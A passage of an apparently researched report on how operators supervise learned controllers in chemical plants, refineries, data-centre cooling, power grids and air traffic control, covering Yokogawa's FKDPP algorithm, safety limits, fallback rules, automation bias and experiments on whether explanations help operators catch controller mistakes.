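A member of the production team told Yokogawa that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether it was OK to stop the AI. They were nervous because it "could do things with the valves that they had not thought of". Yokogawa's own summary of the period says that only monitoring was needed.

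These calls support part of Naagarajan's argument. The operators wanted to switch off a controller whose moves they couldn't follow, much as Forbes and colleagues found with MPC. Six months of reviewing its proposals hadn't prevented this for every operator. Some of the calls might have been unnecessary if someone on shift could have looked up the reason for a strange valve move.

The operators could stop the controller at any time, but some of them called to ask permission first. The delay probably does little harm on a slow column. In an emergency, though, an operator who feels the need to phone someone first has less control than the procedures allow.

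Later the operators became comfortable with the controller. The team said they were confident because the plant has separate safety instrumentation and because they could "simply stop the AI" and go back to normal operation. Neither safeguard depends on understanding why the controller moved a valve. A high-level alarm, for example, works just as well when the operator doesn't know what caused the high level.

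So explanation mattered most while the engineers were deciding whether to trust the controller with the column. Once it was running, experience, limits and an easy way to switch back seem to have mattered most. This counts against putting explainability first for daily operation, though it doesn't refute Naagarajan, since the operators might have done better with explanations as well. The slowness of the process probably helped. Operators had managed it with an adjustment every 15 minutes, so they would usually have had time to see the level drifting and step in.

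Returning to manual control may get harder with time. For these two valves, "normal operation" meant an experienced person adjusting them by hand day and night. Masutani names the retirement of experienced staff as one of the industry's main problems, and operators who joined after 2022 may never have run the column manually for a whole shift. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn about this loss of skill. The companies' accounts don't mention regular practice in manual control, which would be a simple way to keep the fallback usable. When engineers try out a new model, the team can also return to the current one.

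Some of the confidence may also be excessive. The team put the controller's reliability at 100% when asked. This could be a fair summary of what they had seen or a sign of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Years of good operation would produce either. A better test would be to introduce a fault in a training simulator, such as a level gauge that reads too low, and time how long the operators take to stop the controller. No published account describes the Yokkaichi operators catching a bad action, so the case offers little evidence about whether they could.

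The team also said that people can learn new techniques by watching the controller make moves that no human would think of. Explanations would therefore be useful even when operators have no need to overrule the controller. An operator who understands the reason for an unusual valve move could use it during manual operation, but copying it without knowing when it works might make things worse.

The controller clearly replaced one of the operators' tasks, but it is unclear whether it replaced any operators. In 2021 the Liaison Council listed having fewer people on duty around the clock as an expected benefit. The later accounts report a lighter workload but give no staffing figures.

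### How FKDPP learns

Yokogawa's algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), is a type of reinforcement learning that uses kernel functions where many recent methods use a deep neural network. Yokogawa developed it with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, where Takamitsu Matsubara's group had created an earlier version, KDPP, for robots.

Takami, Asahizawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Applying Reinforcement Learning to Real Equipment System for Process Control*, confirm that KDPP uses kernels to estimate how much reward the controller can expect. A kernel measures how similar two states are. A common choice is

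k(s, sᵢ) = exp(−(s − sᵢ)² / 2σ²)

which is 1 if the states are the same and falls towards 0 as they move apart. In a simple version, the estimated value of action a in state s is a weighted sum over example states from training:

Q(s, a) = Σ wᵢ(a) · k(s, sᵢ)

Suppose a controller was trained on a tank only at levels of 40% and 60%, and σ is 10 percentage points. The action "drain some water" has a learned weight of −1 at 40% and +2 at 60%. If the level is now 55%, its similarities to the two examples are 0.32 and 0.88, so draining has a value of (−1 × 0.32) + (2 × 0.88) = 1.44, which favors draining. At 45% the similarities are reversed and the value is about −0.2, which counts against it.

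Training changes the policy a little at a time. Takami and colleagues measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 if two policies are identical and grows as they differ. In general terms, an update of this kind chooses the new policy π that maximises

Σ π(a) · Q(a) − (1/η) · KL(π, π_old)

where η controls the size of the step. The solution multiplies the old probability of each action by exp(η · Q(a)) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If a policy opens or closes a valve with equal probability, the estimated values are 2 and 1, and η is 1, then the probability of opening the valve rises from 50% to 73%. A greedier method would go straight to 100%, even though the estimates may come from only a few trials.

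The factorial part of the algorithm is for plants with many valves. If each valve has five possible moves, two valves have 25 combinations and twelve have about 244 million. The algorithm splits the decision up by valve, so it has to consider only 10 moves for two valves and 60 for twelve.

Takami and colleagues tested KDPP on a real set of three water tanks, one above another. The controller adjusted a valve that feeds the top tank, and its goal was to hold the level in the bottom tank at 30%. Every two seconds it could change the valve's opening by −3, −1, 0, 1 or 3 percentage points. Its reward was

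R = 0.1 · (30 − |L − 30|)

where L is the level in the bottom tank. The reward is 3 at the target and 2 if the level is 10 points too high or too low.

After 30 trials and about four hours of learning, the controller settled within 82 seconds, while a PID loop took 208 seconds because it overshot. PID then held the average level closer to the target, though, at 29.96% compared with 31.36%. The learned controller took four readings of six measurements in each two-second step. With only one reading per step, it never settled reliably, perhaps because a single reading doesn't show how fast the levels are changing.

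Anyone can check that reward formula quickly, but for the column, the companies describe the goals without giving a formula. Matsubara calls reward design the key to reinforcement learning and credits the column's stability to the process knowledge that went into the reward. An engineer reviewing the controller would therefore want to see how much weight the reward gives a kilogram of steam relative to a given deviation in level.

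### What carries over to neural controllers

Kernel methods can be similar to neural networks. *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (2020) presents a version for a simulated chemical plant that approximates the kernel to cope with many measurements. Such approximations usually pass the state through many fixed random functions and learn only how to weight the results. *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control* also uses such random features. The result is close to a neural network with one hidden layer in which only the last set of weights is trained, and nobody could tell from those weights why the controller moved a valve.

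When a kernel still compares the present state with stored examples, a program can easily detect that none of them is close and warn the operator. In the tank with examples at 40% and 60%, a level of 95% has a similarity of only about 0.002 to the nearer one. An ordinary neural network gives an output at 95% just as it does at 55%, so engineers have to add a separate check.

FKDPP also needs few trials: about 30, according to Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues (2025) in *Smart control, real impact*, who contrast it with deep Q-networks, a neural method that needs many more. This advantage matters less if all the training happens in a simulator, where trials are easy to run. Yokogawa's newer service does use deep learning, but for the simulator. A neural network learns to simulate the plant from two years of its data, and FKDPP then trains in that simulation. The network doesn't control the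 valves, but its errors can still end up in the controller, which makes the engineers' search for unexplained behaviour more important.

Almost all of the staged release could also be used for a neural policy. Engineers can test the policy in a simulator, compare it with past data, send it back if they can't explain what it does, and have operators approve its proposals for six months. They can also put rule-based limits around it. These limits matter because, as *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) notes, hard constraints remain a major challenge for reinforcement learning in process control. A penalty during training, like the one used for the compressed-air policy, only discourages a controller from crossing a limit. A rule that caps output at 60% enforces the limit even when the controller calls for 80%, regardless of how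 it reached that value.

The explanation test in the design review may not carry over as well to controllers that set more valves. The column's controller sets two, so an experienced engineer can look at a graph of its moves and ask whether each one makes sense. If a dozen valves were moving at once, the engineer would find it much harder to identify unexplained behaviour.

### Fadhili and Kawasaki

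Yokogawa has since installed FKDPP at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Several controllers, which the company calls agents, run a unit that uses a liquid called amine to remove acid gases from natural gas. Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* (2025) reports that, in the two companies' initial results, the unit used 10 to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less electricity, and needed fewer manual interventions. A detailed evaluation was still under way in November 2025.

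The companies trained the agents in simulation, evaluated them and introduced them in three phases, section by section, until the agents controlled the core of the process. Introducing them gradually limits how much can go wrong at once, but it doesn't show how the agents will behave together. Their moves could each be acceptable and still combine badly, as a language model's moves did in Alhazmi's simulated plant.

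In Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025), Yokogawa consultant Karthik Gopalakrishnan says that a human must stay in the loop to make sure the AI isn't "going haywire". He estimates that a typical installation takes one to two years, mostly because of testing. The installation at Yokkaichi took 17 months to reach direct control.

The crude oil unit at the Kawasaki refinery is much larger. It belongs to ENEOS Corporation, the parent group's oil company, which developed the controller with Preferred Networks, a Tokyo AI company. They began with a butadiene extraction unit at the same site. Preferred Networks reports that in a two-day trial in 2021 the system monitored 25 operating factors and adjusted 12 valves. The company also reports that a later version for that unit used 363 sensors for its predictions and adjusted nine valves.

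The crude unit has run under AI control since January 2024. According to Preferred Networks (2024), the system monitors 24 operating factors, uses up to 930 sensors and adjusts 13 valves at once. It keeps the unit stable when the refinery switches crude oils, and the companies report better stability and efficiency than with manual operation. ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists both units as in regular AI operation.

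The system may be a neural controller, but the companies don't say which kind of model it uses. ENEOS (2021) explains that the system learns from past and simulated data how sensor readings relate to valve moves, then predicts the readings and decides how to move the valves. The Liaison Council classifies the method as supervised regression, which means learning to predict numbers from examples. Neural networks can do this, but so can several other methods. A neural network is a reasonable guess because Preferred Networks is best known for deep learning.

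The operators' role is clearer, at least as planned in 2021. The system's output goes directly to the plant while people monitor its status, which makes this supervised mode. Interlocks and safety valves remain in place. Operators still respond to alarms, although one design goal is to minimise them. Under the plan, the refinery would also need fewer people, and some of them would move to looking for equipment faults. ENEOS describes the overall aim as operation that doesn't depend on human skill, which goes further towards replacing operators than anything in Sakura's account.

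Under the Kawasaki plan, the system is supposed to warn operators with the message "this is an unknown field" when the plant leaves the range of the system's training data. The warning doesn't explain any valve move, but operators could use it without understanding the model. When it appears, the controller's good record is no longer a guide, and they should watch more closely or take over. Operators may relax if the system wrongly treats an unfamiliar state as familiar, so the plan limits how often it may make that mistake.

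## Cooling Google's data centres and two commercial buildings

In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind built neural networks that recommended settings for the cooling systems of Google's data centres. Operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out. This advisory mode was the original product, whereas at Yokkaichi it was a stage on the way to direct control. Google's operators asked for a different arrangement, and by 2018 the system was changing the settings itself while they watched, which is supervised mode.

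### From recommendations to direct control

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) attributes the change to feedback from the operators. They had learned some useful practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment, but carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. At the later system's pace of one decision every five minutes, an operator would receive 96 recommendations in an eight-hour shift.

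At least by the developers' account, the operators left advisory mode because of the workload, not because they misunderstood or distrusted the recommendations. Explanations would have added to that workload, because they take time to read.

In the 2018 system, a program in the cloud collects readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. The program picks the combination that should use the least energy within the safety limits and sends it to the data centre. The local control system there checks it again before carrying it out.

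Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms. The program rejects actions whose effects it predicts with low confidence. It checks the chosen action against a list of limits written by the operators, and the local system checks it against a second list. While the AI is in control, a monitor checks for broken limits, and the cloud and the data centre stay in constant communication. If the AI breaks a limit, the plant automatically goes to a neutral state, and a smooth transfer prevents sudden changes. The site's older rules remain as a fallback, and an operator can override the AI at any time.

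None of the eight explains the system's actions to operators. But the operators wrote one of the lists, so they know some of the things the system can't do, even when they don't know why it took a particular action.

At launch, the data centres used about 12% less energy per unit of cooling than they had before AI control. Nine months later, the saving was about 30%. Google compared the sites with their own past, so the figure may include the effects of weather or other improvements. Google had also restricted the AI to a narrower range of settings for safety, accepting smaller savings as a result. These tighter limits probably ruled out some of the settings that operators would previously have rejected during vetting.

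Dan Fuenffinger, one of the operators, called it "amazing" that the AI had learned to use winter weather to make colder water than usual. Similar surprises made the operators at Yokkaichi nervous. Google chose which operator to quote, so other data centre operators may have been less pleased.

### What data-centre operators run now

It is unclear how much of Google's cooling the 2018 system, or a successor, controls today. *Driving sustainable innovation for society* reports that in 2025 Google's data centres used 9 watts for cooling and power distribution for every 100 watts of computing. The average in an industry survey was 54 watts. Google doesn't say what controls the cooling, and efficient buildings and equipment could account for much of the difference.

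Data Centre Magazine (2026) still cites the 2016 result for Google's system, a 40% cut in cooling energy. Jadhav and Liu (2026), in *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, note that Lazic and colleagues criticised this figure in 2018, partly because outsiders couldn't reproduce it. Lazic and colleagues documented a 17.9% cost reduction with model predictive control at Google's data centres.

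Meta reported more recent field results in *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024). In a pilot that began in 2021, a learned policy directly sets how much air the fans supply to Meta's servers. On average, the fans in the pilot region used 20% less energy, and water use fell by 4%. In 2024 Meta was extending the system to its other existing data centres. The policy replaced a simple automatic calculation rather than an operator's decision. Meta doesn't describe what its operators do while the policy runs.

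A more detailed trial took place in a commercial data centre in China, in two server rooms that host a large video-sharing website. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a neural policy on 15 to 20 months of past records from each room, instead of letting it learn by trial and error. The policy ran for more than 2,000 hours in 2024. Every five minutes it set the fan speeds and cold-water valves of up to 11 cooling units, and the researchers saw no violation of the 25 °C limit on the air reaching the servers.

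The cooling units used 14 to 21% less energy per unit of server energy than under PID control. The highest figures, 20% and 21%, come from runs of one to two days in autumn, which Zhan and colleagues compared with two days of PID control in May, so part of the difference may be due to the season. The figures exclude the chillers that supply the cold water, although the researchers checked that the water's temperature and the speed of its pumps stayed about the same.

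The data centre's operator initially let the researchers control only four cooling units in each room. It later let them control six and then all of them, based on the policy's good results rather than on explanations of its behaviour.

The equipment receives the average of this policy's last five outputs, which would make its settings harder to explain. If the policy raises its output for a fan from 50% to 80% and holds it there, the fan first goes to 56% and takes 20 minutes to reach 80%. Even an accurate explanation of the latest output would account for only a fifth of the setting on the operator's screen.

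Many cooling plants have no learned controller. Jadhav and Liu report that cooling pumps at the Frontier supercomputer in Tennessee run at fixed speeds, one for winter and a higher one for summer, and move 2.9 times as much water as the computer needs to stay within its temperature limit. In a model of the plant, a conventional optimiser with no neural network saved 27.8% of the energy while respecting limits on how fast the equipment could change. A large saving may therefore reflect wasteful old settings rather than the quality of the new controller.

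Field trials are still rare. Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, classified 28 studies of data-centre control from their abstracts. Researchers had tested 18 of the controllers only in simulation and 5 on physical hardware or in a working data centre.

### How the controller in the Trane trials chooses an action

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues worked with Trane, a supplier of building management systems, to adapt Google's algorithm to large buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the algorithm in far more detail than Google had. The controller runs a chiller plant, which makes cold water for air conditioning. Chillers remove heat from the water, and cooling towers release the heat outdoors. Normally, fixed rules determine which machines run and at what setpoints.

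Every five minutes, the learned controller goes through these steps:

1. It reads 50 measurements, such as temperatures and flow rates.
2. It generates about 100,000 combinations of 12 settings, such as the temperature setpoint of each chiller and the number of pumps running. All of them obey 59 fixed limits on the settings.
3. For each combination, ten neural networks predict the plant's average power use over the next 15 minutes, along with the highest or lowest values of 24 quantities that have limits, such as the temperature of the cold water.
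4. It discards every combination that it predicts will break one of these 24 limits.
5. It usually chooses the remaining combination with the best score for energy use.

The networks are therefore predictive models inside an optimiser, as in MPC with a neural model. Each starts with different random weights and sees the training data in a different order. They tend to agree about familiar situations and disagree about unfamiliar ones, so the controller uses their standard deviation, σ, as a measure of uncertainty. If μ is the average of the ten predictions, the controller keeps an action only if

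μ(temperature) + σ(temperature) ≤ limit

and then chooses the action with the lowest value of

μ(power) + σ(power)

Suppose the cold water must stay at or below 7 °C, and there are only three possible actions:

| Action | Power (kW) | Highest water temperature (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 400 ± 10 | 6.9 ± 0.3 |
| B | 410 ± 30 | 6.5 ± 0.2 |
| C | 420 ± 5 | 6.4 ± 0.1 |

Action A has the lowest predicted power, and its predicted temperature is within the limit. But adding the uncertainty raises that temperature to 7.2 °C, which is over the limit, so the controller discards A. B and C stay within the limit, at 6.7 and 6.5 °C. The controller then adds the uncertainty to their predicted power, which gives 410 + 30 = 440 for B and 420 + 5 = 425 for C. It chooses C, even though B would probably use less energy.

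In 5% of decisions, the controller explores instead. It subtracts the uncertainty, which gives B a score of 380 and C a score of 415, and then chooses at random, favouring the lower score. B is now the more likely choice because the controller would learn more from it. The controller decides every five minutes, so it explores about 14 times a day.

A program could accurately tell an operator that the controller rejected A because the water might have exceeded 7 °C, but it could not explain why the networks predicted 6.9 °C. It would also have to recognise the exploratory decisions. The controller chose B to try it out, so the program would be giving a false reason if it said B was the most efficient choice.

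Ten networks can also agree closely on a setting's effect and be wrong, because none of them has learned it. In the historical data, the fixed rules had often used the same settings, so early networks could predict power use from conditions alone and did not learn the settings' effects.

The engineers found the fault by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what they knew about the plant. For example, two chillers use more energy than one at a low cooling load, but less at a high load. The engineers worked out a few dozen such relationships and decided whether to deploy a model mainly by how well it matched them on average. They accepted some loss of accuracy on ordinary predictions in return. Like the design review at Yokkaichi, these checks helped engineers judge a controller before it ran the plant, but gave operators no explanations of individual decisions.

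The engineers wrote rules for the number of chillers and left most of the other settings to the learned controller. A chiller must not switch on or off more than once every two hours, so a 15-minute prediction isn't enough to decide whether to stop one.

### The live trials

Luo and colleagues tested the controller at two sites for three months each. One was a chiller plant that served several university buildings, and the other was a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The learned controller and Trane's fixed rules ran each plant on alternate days. The researchers ignored the first two hours after each changeover and compared the two methods over hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads.

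The learned controller used about 9% less energy than the fixed rules at one site and 13% less at the other. This is better evidence than Google's comparison with its own past, because both controllers ran the same equipment in the same season. The fixed rules were also a fairly strong baseline, since engineers had tuned them before the trials. The savings were smaller in hot weather and at high loads. The trials ran during the transition between warmer and cooler weather, so the savings over a whole year could differ.

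The controller always stayed within the limits on its own settings. It stayed within the other 24 limits most of the time, about as often as the fixed rules did. Sometimes both violated a limit because people had set it too tightly. Luo and colleagues allowed some small violations because nobody can guarantee a future water temperature when the weather and the building's use keep changing.

### What the facility managers needed

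Many reinforcement learning methods minimise a discounted total, in which later amounts count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99 per five-minute step, energy used an hour from now would count for only 0.99¹² ≈ 89% as much as energy used now. Luo and colleagues instead used average power over a fixed period, partly because facility managers find this easier to understand. Choosing a more understandable objective at the outset is closer to Rudin's advice than to adding an explanation afterwards. The choice probably did little to weaken learning, as the researchers cite evidence that methods with a fixed horizon often learn just as well.

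The managers also expected the controller to match the fixed rules within a few weeks, a demanding schedule for a system that collects only about 300 examples a day.

But it was harder for the managers to explain the plant to the engineers. They could easily tell whether a particular situation broke a limit, but they had never had to list every limit in advance, let alone write each one as a formula. Some of the limits they gave conflicted, which left the controller with no permitted action. Others stopped it from doing things that the fixed-rule controller did routinely. The engineers discovered this by comparing the two controllers' decisions, and then relaxed the limits with Trane's help.

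The cold water had to stay at or below 45 °F (7.2 °C), yet the controller sometimes set a chiller to 47 °F. The chiller's own thermometer read two degrees higher than the main one, so a setpoint of 47 °F produced water at 45 °F on the main thermometer. Without an explanation, an operator who saw only the setpoint might reasonably have switched off a controller that was working correctly.

Maintenance staff would need the same information. If a technician corrected the chiller's thermometer, a setpoint of 47 °F would produce water two degrees above the limit until the networks adjusted to the change. The networks retrained every day on all the data collected so far, so one day of new readings might not be enough.

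### Do operators disable systems they don't understand?

*Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* claims that an operator who doesn't trust a system will disable it, and that a facility manager can't trust a system without understanding its decisions. If so, a controller whose decisions the manager doesn't understand will be disabled and save no energy, however well it performs in tests. The claim comes from two Austrian research projects and discussions with their partners, including facility managers. The paper doesn't report how often anyone disabled a controller, and its authors acknowledge that they may have seen what they expected to see.

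The same paper gives a different reason for disabling a system. When lights flicker or temperatures swing, occupants complain, and the loss of trust often leads operators to turn the system off even after someone has fixed the fault. In that case the controller has performed badly, and explaining the flickering wouldn't make the occupants more comfortable.

The Trane trials provide some field evidence on why the controller was shut off. The plant returned to the fixed rules automatically if the controller broke a limit by too much, or if a software bug or conflicting limits stopped it from producing an action. Trane and the researchers could also switch the controller off if they were uncomfortable with its recommendations, and only a person could switch it back on. Luo and colleagues don't report how often each happened, but they mention that some shutdowns led them to problems in the sensor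 data, so at least some had technical causes.

Discomfort with a recommendation is the cause that best fits the claim, and it is plausible because operators have switched off MPC for the same reason. But Google's operators asked for the system to control cooling directly, even though it had surprised them, and the Chinese data centre's operator extended the policy's control after seeing results. Developers wrote both accounts, and neither includes a record of overrides. Still, the accounts suggest that people can come to trust a controller through its performance, without an explanation of each action.

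The alternating-day design would suit a test of whether explanations help operators. Operators would see explanations on a random half of the days with the learned controller. Researchers would record every shutdown and its cause, then use a simulator to estimate whether the operator had been right. If explanations help, unnecessary shutdowns should fall without a drop in necessary ones.

A readable schedule might reduce the need for explanations. In *Evaluating Performance of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Control Buildings Efficiently*, Goldfeder, Guerra Trigo and colleagues suggest that operators may hesitate to use opaque controllers, though they didn't measure this. In a simulated building, they recorded a learned policy's actions over two weeks and averaged them into blocks of up to eight hours. The resulting schedules performed almost as well as the policy, because a building warms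 and cools slowly. Even a schedule with week-long blocks beat the building's usual schedule.

With eight-hour blocks, an operator would approve three sets of settings a day instead of 288. That would make advisory mode practical again and address the Google operators' complaint about effort. However, the researchers tested each schedule in the same weather as the run that produced it. A real schedule would depend on a forecast, and forecast errors might reduce the gain. Such a schedule would also suit an office better than the Chinese server rooms, where the policy saved energy partly by following changes in the servers' load.

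### What a forgiving plant allows

Luo and colleagues let their controller experiment on the real equipment in their buildings about 14 times a day, and it sometimes broke a limit without serious consequences. Both would be hard to justify in a hazardous plant. Warm water in an office cooling system might make people uncomfortable, but the same kind of experiment on a column full of butadiene could start a fire. At Yokkaichi the controller did its trial and error in a simulator.

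Daily retraining is also easier to accept when errors do little harm. In a hazardous plant, engineers would want to review each new version before it controlled a valve, and that review could take much longer than a day.

The buildings could also fall back on fixed rules, which ran the plant every other day during the trials and so were known to still work. An operator who was unsure about the learned controller could switch to these rules and lose only some energy savings, so intervening safely didn't require much understanding of the controller. If switching off a controller could itself upset a dangerous process, the operator would need a better idea of whether the controller was making a mistake.

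Some cooling systems have less room for error, though. The clinic might have needed stricter limits than the shops, and Zhan and colleagues call their data centre safety-critical because overheating could disrupt its servers. Temperatures in a data centre can also rise quickly. Of their two rooms, the one with the larger load produces about 600 kilowatts of heat. In a hypothetical room with 2,000 cubic metres of air, that much heat would warm the air by about a degree every four seconds if all cooling stopped and nothing else absorbed the heat. Racks, walls and cold pipes would absorb much of it, so the actual rise would be slower, but an operator might still have only minutes to respond. If a controller wrongly stopped the fans, an automatic return to the old rules would protect the servers better than an explanation or an override button.

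## Grid and air traffic control rooms: whether explanations improve supervision

Naagarajan's argument depends on the claim that operators who receive explanations supervise a controller better than operators who don't. Experiments can test this, and the best measure is how many of the controller's mistakes operators catch. Researchers have more often measured whether operators like the advice, accept it or feel that they understand it, but an operator could do all three and still miss every mistake.

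### Why watching a controller is hard

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers often automate a task because they consider people unreliable, and then rely on a person to notice when the automation fails. Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if hardly anything happens on it. The evidence came from experiments in the 1940s in which Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second.

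People who only watch also lose situation awareness, their grasp of what the system is doing and what will happen next. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris had volunteers make navigation decisions with an expert system at five levels of automation, from none to full. After the expert system failed, volunteers who had worked with full automation understood the situation less well and took longer to decide for themselves.

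A reliable controller can be harder to supervise than an erratic one. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), volunteers flew a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. They caught 82% of the system's failures when its reliability varied, but 33% when it stayed constant. The problem disappeared when the gauges were their only task, but control-room operators usually have several.

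Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured automation bias in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students did a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. Students without the aid responded correctly to 97% of the important events. Students with the aid responded to only 59% of the events it failed to report. They followed its wrong recommendations about 65% of the time, although accurate gauges in front of them showed that the recommendations were wrong.

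These students already had the evidence they needed. An explanation would have added to it, but would have helped only if they had compared it with the gauges.

### A grid assistant that warns of its own failures

One response is to stop expecting operators to pay constant attention. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a power network with trust*, proposed an assistant that runs a power grid and alerts the operator when it has little confidence in its actions. They turned the idea into a competition in which each program had to keep a simulated grid running through 24 separate weeks while an opponent disconnected a power line about once a day.

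If a line stays overloaded too long, it disconnects automatically. Its current then moves to other lines, which may overload in turn until part of the grid blacks out. A valid alarm had to come 10 to 60 minutes before a blackout, ideally 35, so that an operator would have time to study the problem. It also had to specify one of three areas of the grid, and an alarm for the wrong area lost a third of the points.

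A program could warn of every blackout by sounding the alarm all the time, so Marot and colleagues gave it a limited budget, α, to represent the operator's attention. At each five-minute step,

α(next) = α − 1 if the program raises an alarm

α(next) = α + 1.5/288 if it doesn't

There are 288 steps in a day, so the budget recovers by 1.5 a day, up to a maximum of 3. A program that raises three alarms in a row must then wait 16 hours before it can raise another.

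The best program used a neural network to predict how each action would change the flow through the lines, and simulated the most promising sequences of up to four actions. It avoided a blackout in 16 of the 24 weeks and gave a valid warning before 5 of its 8 blackouts. The runner-up also avoided a blackout in 16 weeks and gave a valid warning before 4 of its 8.

An operator could do something with these warnings, but not as much as the numbers suggest. The published scores imply that only one of the nine valid alarms named the right area, whereas random guessing would have got about three. The best program also raised 0.63 alarms a day over roughly 130 simulated days. That makes about 80 alarms for 5 useful warnings, and an operator might well start to ignore them. (Some of the other alarms may have been reasonable, since the program could have been in real difficulty and then saved the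 grid.)

The failures of better controllers may also be harder to predict. Marot and colleagues tested a simple rule that raises an alarm when one line is out of service and another is overloaded. When they added it to a program that took no action, it correctly warned of 14 of 24 blackouts. When they added it to a much more capable program, it warned of only 10. An improved rule warned of 21 with the first program and 13 with the second. The capable program solves the simple problems by itself, so its remaining failures have complicated causes that a simple rule can't detect. An operator would presumably also find those failures the hardest to diagnose in 35 minutes.

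All of this work represented the operator with a formula. A real operator might become inattentive after a quiet week or stop trusting an assistant that kept naming the wrong area, and the budget accounts for neither effect. AI4REALNET, a European project that develops assistants for power grids, railways and air traffic, still included an alarm function in a recent presentation (AI4REALNET, 2026). According to CORDIS, the EU's research portal, the project's evaluation plan has 62 performance indicators, 12 scenarios and protocols for measuring operators' workload and trust.

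A low-confidence alarm, like the "unknown field" warning planned for the Kawasaki refinery, shows an operator in supervised mode when to look but gives no explanation.

### Explanations for air traffic controllers

Air traffic controllers have taken part in some of the most direct tests of advice that comes with an explanation. Their basic task is to keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. When two aircraft are on course to come closer than that, the controller tells one of them to change direction, height or speed.

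MAHALO, a European project supported by the SESAR Joint Undertaking, tested whether air traffic controllers respond better to advice that resembles their own style, comes with an explanation, or does both. Its researchers expected explanations to matter most when the advice was unfamiliar. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* calls a system that does something strange "peculiar" if the controller understands why and "stupid" if the controller doesn't.

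Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, report the main experiment. It involved 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, 32 of whom provided usable data. Several weeks beforehand, they each solved 36 conflicts by hand so that the researchers could learn their habits. They then received three kinds of advice:

- Personal advice followed the controller's own habits.
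- Group advice followed the habits of the controllers as a group.
- Optimal advice ignored their habits and aimed to keep the aircraft apart with little deviation from their routes.

Each kind of advice came with one of three levels of explanation. The lowest was a line showing the new heading. The second added a diagram with the unsafe headings marked in red. The highest also added a sentence giving the reason for the advice and how far apart the aircraft would pass. Every controller dealt with two conflicts under each of the nine combinations, for 18 runs per controller.

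Only the group advice came from a neural network. The researchers had too few examples to train a network for each controller, so they derived the personal advice from patterns in that person's solutions. The optimal advice came from a conventional formula whose settings a reinforcement-learning program had adjusted.

The amount of explanation had no significant main effect on acceptance, agreement, workload or any other measure. If anything, responses were slightly less favourable with more explanation.

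The kind of advice did matter, but not consistently. In one of the Italian conflicts, the controllers agreed most with the optimal advice. They changed the passing distance it proposed by 0.54 nautical miles on average, compared with 1.62 for the personal advice. In one of the Swedish conflicts, they agreed least with the optimal advice. Westin and colleagues conclude that personalisation makes advice more acceptable, but this fits the Swedish results much better than the Italian ones. In that Italian conflict, controllers who saw only the heading rated the optimal advice as more like their own solution than the personal advice was, so the personal advice probably hadn't captured their style.

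The full explanation may still have been useful. Some controllers habitually leave more space between aircraft than others. In the other Italian conflict, controllers whose habits were close to the optimal advice typically kept its passing distance when they saw the full explanation. The rest changed it by a median of 2.57 nautical miles. The explanation stated the passing distance, so controllers who disliked it could see what to change. Westin and colleagues argue that explanations should help controllers make informed decisions, even if they reject more advice as a result. The project's final report, CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, adds that a good explanation of bad advice should lower acceptance.

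That is the effect a supervisor needs, but MAHALO didn't test it. Westin and colleagues don't report giving controllers deliberately faulty advice, and a controller who changes one safe passing distance to another hasn't caught a mistake. The controllers also saw the same two conflicts nine times each, so they may hardly have needed an explanation by the later runs.

Hurter, Degas and colleagues tested more elaborate explanations in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, with 21 participants, some experienced controllers and the rest students near the end of their training. The advice came from a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters candidate solutions and keeps mostly the best ones. One display showed only the solution. Another added a heat map of the safe and unsafe routes the algorithm had explored. A third presented the solution as a storyboard, with an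 alternative and the latest safe moment to act.

In the hard conflicts, the average rating for "I understand why the proposed solution has been generated" was 3.44 out of 5 for all three displays, so the explanations didn't make people feel they understood the reason better. In the debriefings, all 11 experienced controllers preferred the plain solution, mainly because it let them decide faster.

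Some participants also found that advice they disagreed with made them doubt their own solution, and this happened more often to students. Others worried that controllers who came to trust the tool would stop checking it. Many thought the explanations would be more useful in training or planning, where people have more time.

CORDIS also notes that advice can add to a controller's work, because the controller may still find a solution alone and then has to compare it with the advised one. Bainbridge made the same point in 1983, citing an experiment in which computer advice made performance worse because people still decided for themselves and checking the advice was extra work.

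### The spiking-network study

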